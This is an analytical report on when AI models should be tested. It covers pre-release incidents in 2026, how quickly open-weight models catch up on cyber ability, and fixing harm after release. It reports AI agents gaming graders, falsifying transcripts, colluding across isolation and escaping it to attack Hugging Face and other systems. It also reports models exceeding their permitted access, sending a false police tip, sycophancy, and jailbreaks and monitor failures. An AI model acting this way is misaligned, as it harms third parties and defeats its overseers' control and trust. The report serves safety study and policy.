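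Testers can build tasks, recruit experts and time human volunteers long before a model arrives. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, show mathematically why they should. Their model puts dangerous capabilities on a single scale. If a model's true level is *y*, the chance that testers notice it has passed a threshold *T* is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from *T* to *y*

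where *r(u)* is how sensitive the tests are at danger level *u*. Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level matter. Easier ones can't show that it has crossed the threshold, and it will fail harder ones.

Suppose the scale counts doublings in task length and *r* is 1 throughout. Testers have a 63 percent chance of noticing (1 − e⁻¹) by the time a model is one doubling past the threshold, and an 86 percent chance after two doublings. If nobody has built tests for the first doubling, the chance stays at zero until that doubling ends and reaches 63 percent only at the end of the second. The missing tests therefore delay the warning by one doubling, which takes 3.6 months at METR's current pace.

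Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests slightly beyond today's best models and much harder ones. The nearer tests track steady progress, and the harder ones limit how late a warning can be if progress suddenly speeds up. In their equation, they assume testers can rank dangers, which is difficult when one model is good at hacking and another at biology. Every test would also be less sensitive than its designers think if a model deliberately underperformed.

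AI is not yet much help with building the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. If models become good at this, the years of preparation could shrink considerably, but testers would then have to trust AI systems to design the tests for their successors.

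Developers can also let testers test snapshots of a model during training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued in a post quoted by Axios that testing should move to this stage anyway, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Some assessments are already done independently of release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month studying the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Another proposal is to place evaluators permanently inside AI companies.

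Automated benchmarks suit snapshots best, because testers can easily repeat them and see a trend. Expert red-teamers can learn how a model behaves from an early version and return to the same weak points later. But the final safeguards may not exist yet, in which case testers can't measure how well they work. Later training can also add skills or change how readily the model refuses requests, and the finished product may include tools that the snapshot lacked. METR tested an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, so its results might not hold for the released model, even though the work took place in the last week before release.

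Testers can allow for some of this by adding a margin. In November 2025, METR estimated the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later. It assumed that OpenAI might already have been using an equally good model internally for 60 days, extended the trend at the fast end of its plausible range, and got a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It rounded this up to 20 hours and judged that even such a model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or surviving on its own outside human control.

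GPT-5.6 Sol came out two months after the period covered by that forecast. Under METR's usual rule for treating cheating, its time horizon was 11.3 hours, well below the limit, but under either of the other two rules it was far above the limit. The forecast gave METR months of warning, which a two-week test could not have done. But by the time METR could check the forecast, its tasks could no longer show clearly whether the forecast was right.

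A developer could combine these methods by giving testers a good snapshot eight weeks before release and the final model one week before. The testers would run all their tests on the snapshot, then repeat a few on the final model and run new tests of its safeguards. If the repeated tests gave matching scores, the earlier results would probably still hold. If the scores differed a lot, the testers would need more time and the developer would have to postpone the release.

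## Risks that arise before release

A model can do damage before any customer uses it, so even a test that starts eight weeks before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, the earliest in January. No customer was using the models in any of these cases.

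### Access comes before review

Developers run snapshots of a model throughout training, test them, and sometimes use them to help develop the next model. To learn computer tasks, a model needs a computer to practise on, so it can act on other systems long before anyone decides whether to sell it. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes training runs in May in which models could download software packages, and at least one in which they also had controlled access to the web.

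Safety tests can give a model even more freedom. A test of hacking ability is meant to measure the most a model can do, so developers switch off the filters that would make a customer's version refuse hacking requests. Preventing harm then depends mostly on keeping the model isolated from the internet.

Models are also taking a larger role in AI research. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) notes that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. A model in that position might sabotage its successor, a danger that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among those that arise before release.

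Both companies used to do their most thorough review at the end of this sequence, but since July they have moved some of it earlier.

| Stage | What the model can newly reach | Review before the July incident | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Software packages, sometimes the web | OpenAI concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning elsewhere | OpenAI extends that monitoring to training; Anthropic secures its training environments better |
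| Capability tests | A practice network, with product safeguards off | Both relied mainly on isolation | OpenAI expects staff to pause a test if they can't dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes; Anthropic sets requirements for outside partners |
| Internal use | Company code and research | OpenAI monitored coding agents; Anthropic held a 24-hour review before staff got Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI plans alignment tests for models it will never release |
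| Release | Customers | Both added safeguards and published test results | Anthropic tests for the faults behind its own incidents |

Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but didn't name any.

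### The attack on Hugging Face

While taking a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

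About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for clues on Hugging Face about how the test was marked so that they could get a passing score anyway. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and against the rules, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

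They ran code in 41 places in the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents get around the block on internet access; around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
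| June 27 | A security alarm goes off, and staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service and shuts it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
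| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the activity that began on July 8, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. An internal team had seen the first signs about 46 days before the break-in. That was enough time to prevent the attack, and longer than most outside testers get with a model. But the staff who saw the signs did not stop the tests, and the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what the communication between agents meant.

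OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the people who received an alarm in June let the test continue, so the new rule on pausing tests may matter more than the improved monitoring.

Testing a finished product would not have helped here, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that only a few staff used. It had also been trained while agents were already leaving each other messages. When OpenAI later examined one of the training runs behind the model, it found that unauthorised communication had become more serious as training went on, though not much more common. Someone could have seen this trend during training.

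The outside investigation did not cover the events in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The records were slightly unreliable because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

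More cases became public in September. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had attacked a software repository and others that had used an old wiki to communicate. Late that month, according to Gioino, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

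Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so the company had missed it for about three months or more. When Anthropic published the findings on July 30, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

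That first search missed a set of runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released the finished model in February without knowing that the earlier version had broken into real systems at most about a month earlier.

| Model | Consequence | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | August |
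| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details from a company, reached several hundred rows of its data and deleted records | July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database | July 24 |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real | July 24 |

In all four cases, the models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. Anthropic at first thought this was mainly an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, further experiments had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, though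 it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. The company has since built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Before acting, the models described the environment as simulated, which was true this time, so these results may not carry over to real systems.

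A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The only serious incidents it found were the same four. This is fairly reassuring about the past, but when one of Anthropic's new monitors was run on the old records, it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Outside testers can cause the same kind of harm. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. The previous section found that outside testers have little time, but giving them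 more also means more runs in which something can go wrong.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed other cases in which Claude had, for example, got around access restrictions or submitted sensitive forms that it should have left alone. Some of the cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

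On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while it was carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. No investigator had received it, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so passing a release check doesn't make a model safe for every later use inside the company.

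### Is release still the important barrier?

Hobbhahn's call for testing during training, quoted by Axios in July, rested on the broader claim that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He is right that harm can occur before release, since models have now damaged outside systems at that stage. He also predicts that the worst harm will occur before release, but the evidence for that is weaker.

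Release still multiplies the number of people who use a model, and so the number of chances for it to fail. A rough way to compare the stages is

expected harm = number of runs × chance of failure per run × damage per failure

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million runs. A test with 50,000 agents would have about a 5 percent chance of revealing the behavior at all. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users ran the model once a week, the behavior would occur about 1,200 times a week.

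The chance of failure per run should fall at release because developers add safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its coding product could cut attacks on off-limits systems to less than 1 percent of the rate in its usual tests. If the same reduction applied in the example, up to 12 failures a week would still occur.

Release also gives access to people who want to cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a by-product of cheating on a test. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of similar agents to attack deliberately, and to become better at it than its own agents were. Most of these people can't use a model that stays inside the company unless they steal it.

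Hobbhahn's argument is strongest where a single failure could be enormous. If a model secretly corrupted the training of its successors, or copied itself somewhere its developer couldn't reach, it would hardly matter how many customers it had. None of the 2026 incidents went that far. Anthropic's models kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the test's automatic grader rather than people.

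For now, release is probably still the more important barrier against misuse, but accidents and misalignment require an earlier check. People disagree about what that check should examine. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who they say have largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis. The evidence fits a middle position fairly well. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. However, OpenAI's agents escaped isolation, and developers can rely less on isolation alone as models become more capable.

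### A gap for testing, or a gap for hiding

If models can do harm before release, a longer period of internal use isn't automatically safer. Testers get more time, but the company's systems are also exposed to an untested model for longer.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how time before release can help. Anthropic tested the model before announcing it, and the results led the company to limit access to a few partners. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI decided before release that its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for dangerous capabilities, so it locked the model down and took extra precautions. Both companies acted because of what their models could do, not because of a launch date.

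The research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack also had a private period, but outsiders learned what it could do only after it had broken into another company. A mandatory waiting period wouldn't solve this by itself, because a company could wait without letting outsiders examine the model properly.

If the time before release is used for testing, there should be evidence of it. Someone outside the company would know that the model exists, have enough access to study it, and be able to publish what they find. After the Hugging Face attack, METR said that outside investigators need to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's summary. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with over a thousand unredacted transcripts and help from staff, but only after the harm was done.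 Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, so that they could notice a problem during training. Some laws now cover companies' internal use of models, but most access of this kind still depends on the company's consent.

Outsiders may soon miss much more of what AI companies develop. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, extended the recent trend in release dates and projected a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He doubted that daily releases would make sense and suspected that new models would by then be private by default. His extrapolation is very simple, but a shorter gap between models would be enough to leave outside testers behind. At the current rate of progress measured by METR, a company that kept its best model private for six months could be using one that handles tasks about three times as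 long as any public model can.

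## How soon open-weight models catch up

The best open-weight models match what the best closed models could do roughly two to seven months earlier, depending on the test. For about that long, a new hacking ability is available only through companies that can refuse requests and cut off abusers. Security teams can find thousands of software flaws in that time, but users aren't protected from a flaw until someone fixes it and they install the fix.

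### Why copying a capability gets cheaper

The first model to do something new is usually expensive to train, and later ones can do the same thing for much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to two kinds of progress. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more computing, and training methods improve, so the same computing produces a better model. They cite estimates that computing per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given score in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of a given score about every six and a half months:

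1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/9) ≈ 6.5 months

Over four years, the cost would fall about 160-fold. This is close to the drop for one standard photo-recognition test, where training a program to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The rate for language models may differ, but at the 160-fold rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $8 million two years later.

Pilz and colleagues describe an *access effect*, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, in which each developer gets a better model for the same money. The richest companies can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, while smaller ones gain the same abilities a year or two later.

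For simplicity, their model assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves. In practice, one developer can pay for the training and publish the weights, and then everyone else needs only a computer that can run the AI model. The computing power needed to run a model with a given level of performance also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

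Some dangerous abilities may never be exclusive to the frontier companies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a large part in developing biological weapons.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner bases a policy argument on falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A policy can have a *frontier target*, which is whichever models are the most capable at the time, or a *fixed-capability target*, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Governments have a realistic chance of restricting frontier models because few organisations can build the computing clusters that train them. A fixed capability gets harder to restrict every year because the computing needed to reproduce it keeps getting cheaper.

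Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium over time. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner thinks trying to keep dangerous AI from criminals forever would be just as invasive, and would fail anyway.

Toner would instead make the most of the adaptation buffer, the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but most attackers can't do it yet. Power companies could rework their security in that time, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these only as examples.

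The buffer can be longer or shorter than the open-weight lag. It starts earlier if a forecast convinces people before any closed model has the ability, and later if a developer overlooks the ability or keeps it secret. Toner suggests extending it at both ends, through better forecasts and through limited delays before an ability becomes widely available.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers take an open model's score on some test and look up when a closed model first did as well:

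lag at release = date the weights became public − date a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from 2024 to 2026 on one index of general ability. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date.

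The 64 days matter more to someone preparing for a particular ability to spread, because only closed models performed at this level during that time. The 93 days measure how dated the best open model had become by December. The 64 days are a minimum, since Kimi may also have been the first open model to reach some lower scores that closed models had passed earlier.

Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag have hardly changed. Emberson (2025) gave around three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*. Edwards and Emberson (2026) gave four months for the period since January 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

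Open models are further behind on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model in October. Stewart reported that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some scores on this index come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 had been out for about a month by then, so its lag at release was probably closer to five or six months.

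In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

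| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar score | Lag at release | Lag on a later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days (December 3) |
| Amazon Ergo | General index | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days (December 3) |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Probably 5–6 months | 6–7 months (October 16) |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | – |
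| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | – |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers tested different skills. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, though AISI considers the long attack weaker evidence because it had few such tests. The estimates also depend on which closed models the researchers count. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, which leaves out Claude Mythos Preview. Counting from when a company first had an ability privately would make every lag longer.

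The shorter lag AISI found in 2026 may not last. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, argues that the lag moves in cycles, growing when a frontier company finds something that works and shrinking as others work out how it was done. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

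Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview less than six months after Anthropic announced it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat GLM-5.3's arrival as the point when open models acquired abilities like those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which published the analysis, competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Mythos Preview's 165.

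### What the scores leave out

A model can score well on tests and still be poor at ordinary work. Stewart reports that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. This suggests the practical lag is longer than the general indexes show. Hacking scores may also exaggerate what a model can do against a well-defended company, because AISI's simulated networks had no security staff defending them.

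The scores understate the danger of open models in other ways too. AISI did not use special instructions or tools to get the most out of the models, as a determined attacker would. Open models also cost less to run. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on that test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

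The scores also don't measure whether a model will help a criminal. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it. A criminal may get more use from an open model that is five months behind than from a frontier model that refuses, and nobody can withdraw an open model once its weights are released.

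### Finding a flaw is only the first step

The partners that got Mythos Preview in April through the Project Glasswing programme have used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, and someone then has to repair each one.

In a hypothetical case, defenders report 5,000 flaws to the software's maintainers, who repair 200 in the first month. At that pace, the rest would take another 24 months, several times the open-weight lag. The danger would fall faster than the backlog if the maintainers started with the worst flaws. AI can also help write repairs, but someone still has to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else.

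Developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, who remain vulnerable until they install it. Attackers can study that code to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. In an isolated test environment, the model produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users, for about $1,000 each. Stewart reports that the researchers could not do the same with Chrome.

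This result leaves defenders much less time. The open-weight lag gives them months to find and repair a flaw, but once they publish a fix, people may have to install it before an attacker can analyze it with a model. Publishing fixes faster therefore helps only if people also install them faster.

Keeping a fix secret until everyone is ready is difficult too. In October 2026, several groups used GPT-5.6 Sol to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *The Hackening* that the maintainers planned to distribute the fix before announcing the flaws, but the fix became public more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, who decided to release the fixed version early, said his team had heard from one of the original researchers the previous Friday that something was coming in PHP. The team independently found the same flaw that night.

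### How much harm has followed

Ordinary people don't seem to have suffered more attacks so far. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced one. The June poll came around the launch of Claude Fable 5, a closed model. GLM-5.3 was still very new in September, so the polls provide little evidence about the effect of open models of its strength. They also don't measure attacks on companies, which may be more attractive targets.

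Counts of newly disclosed flaws are a poor measure of danger, because they also rise when defenders find and repair flaws, which makes everyone safer. Epoch AI notes that disclosures of severe flaws rose sharply after Mythos Preview, almost certainly in part because AI made flaws easier to find, and perhaps also because more people were looking for them.

Attacks themselves are a better measure. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 177 reported attacks in 2026 up to November 17 in which the attackers used AI or credibly may have, compared with 80 in all of 2025. In 79 of the 177, or 45 percent, AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself, up from 16 percent in 2025. The database includes only published cases, so the numbers would also rise if journalists and security firms took more interest in these attacks.

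Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, has argued that warnings about them went too far. In early autumn, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, little seemed to have changed. October then brought so many critical software flaws, including those in PHP, that people named it Black October.

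In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) concludes, somewhat nervously, that he mostly wasn't. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. But an attack takes several steps, and a model that completes one of them hasn't yet harmed anyone. An attacker with a working Firefox exploit, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website. Lambert also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that they are responding. A week earlier, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) had similarly concluded in *The cyberpocalypse is here* that the predicted trouble was real but looked different from what people had imagined.

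Lambert's original argument doesn't account for the roughly five months defenders had spent working with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived. A calm September therefore doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had got such a model in April. Lambert could still be right if defenders repaired few important flaws in those months, because their head start would then explain little of the calm. Attackers may also have needed more than a month to put GLM-5.3 to use.

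### When the buffer is long enough

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, describes adaptation as a repeating cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, develops a response and puts it in place. The buffer is long enough if

buffer ≥ time to assess + time to develop a response + time to put it in place

For a browser that updates itself, all three steps might take a few weeks, so a lag of four to seven months is more than enough for a flaw that the developer knows about. A hospital that receives the same warning on the same day might need years to replace equipment that runs on old software, so the lag would be too short even if the software's maintainers work quickly.

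Defenders also need enough capacity to deal with several threats at once. If each response takes 12 months and a new dangerous ability reaches the frontier every four months, defenders will always have three responses running at the same time once the first ones are under way. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

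Defenders can make up for a short lag by starting early. If a response takes a year and open models catch up after five months, defenders who wait for a closed model to show the ability will finish seven months too late. If they start eight months before the closed model shows it, based on a forecast, they will finish a month before open models catch up. They will sometimes prepare for an ability that arrives late or never, but many of the preparations, such as replacing old software, are useful anyway.

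Defenders can also use stronger models than most attackers have. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest AI companies to be able to offer tools that detect attacks by weaker models. This advantage helps more with software than with biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

The time that the open-weight lag gives defenders can also disappear without warning. Toner points out that someone might invent a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Everyone with a copy could then have the new ability at about the same time as the frontier companies.

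In biology, the buffer probably began some time ago. Toner considered the forecast clear enough when OpenAI wrote that its Deep Research tool was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stockpiles, disease monitoring and factories that can quickly produce vaccines could all take longer to build than the longest open-weight lag in the table. The trial with laboratory novices took eight months to report on models from mid-2025, so a government that waits for such results before it starts building will probably be too late.

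Toner does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

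## Finding and undoing harm after release

A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can change or withdraw the model after release to deal with faults that testers missed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, five days after starting to release it. Eight months later, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images of real people. The companies that run Grok and the social network X took 17 days after learning of the problem to block such requests on X. Correction after release works best on harm that appears quickly and stops when the model changes, and much less well on harm that builds up over months or that nobody can reverse.

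### The case for releasing early

OpenAI releases a system, learns from how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump. That was a reason to treat each early system with far more caution than its abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

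Real use reveals faults that tests miss, partly because there is so much more of it. Twenty testers who each hold 50 conversations a day need two working weeks to complete 10,000. If 500 million people each hold one conversation a day, they complete that many in under two seconds, and many of those people will want things that no tester thought of.

Frequent releases also make each increase in capability smaller. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, task length would grow about tenfold between yearly releases (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10) and about 21 percent between monthly ones.

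In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate a broader version of this argument. Narayanan thinks many safety measures make the world more fragile because they try to keep a danger out completely. If such a measure fails, society faces the danger at full strength, without the "immune system" it would have developed against weaker versions. If weak models spread first, defences can improve along with the models.

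Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, was unsure that defence would keep up with attack, because powerful misaligned AI systems might work together against people, and defenders then couldn't rely on some systems to keep others in check. The Hugging Face attack gives this worry some support, since hundreds of agents joined in. Cotra also feared that companies would develop their strongest systems mostly through internal use, which would leave the public no weaker versions to practise on. Narayanan agreed that the argument assumes a warning will come in time, and thought that if none came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things.

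According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's post leans towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hardest to get for slow or unusual harms, which may not appear until many people have used the model.

### From detection to repair

To correct a fault, someone first has to detect it, perhaps from complaints, usage statistics or news reports. Engineers then diagnose the cause, managers decide what to do, and the company repairs or withdraws the model. A rough measure of the harm in the meantime is

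exposure = users affected per day × days until the fix

Suppose a fault affects one user in 1,000 each day and the company takes five days to fix it. A service with 1 million daily users would have 1,000 cases a day and 5,000 in total. A service with 500 million would have 500,000 a day and 2.5 million in total. To keep its total down to 5,000, the larger service would have to fix the fault in 14 minutes.

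However, large services can detect faults sooner. Suppose 1 percent of affected users complain and staff notice a pattern after 50 complaints. Both services reach that point after 5,000 cases, which takes the small one five days and the large one 14 minutes. If diagnosis, decision and repair then take two more days, the small service adds 2,000 cases and the large one adds a million. For common faults, a very large service therefore gains little from detecting them faster and a great deal from acting quickly once they are detected.

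Some faults are so rare that they will come to light only after a product has reached mass use. If a fault affects one user in 10 million each day, a service with 1 million users has a case about every ten days, which is probably too few for anyone to see a pattern. A service with 500 million users has 50 cases a day.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, in about a year. The update released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

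OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good. An A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users', had also looked good. But none of the checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the model.

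OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably encouraged agreement. Combined, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it also relied on what users liked.

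By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They still had an older model that worked, so they could switch back to it before they fully understood the cause.

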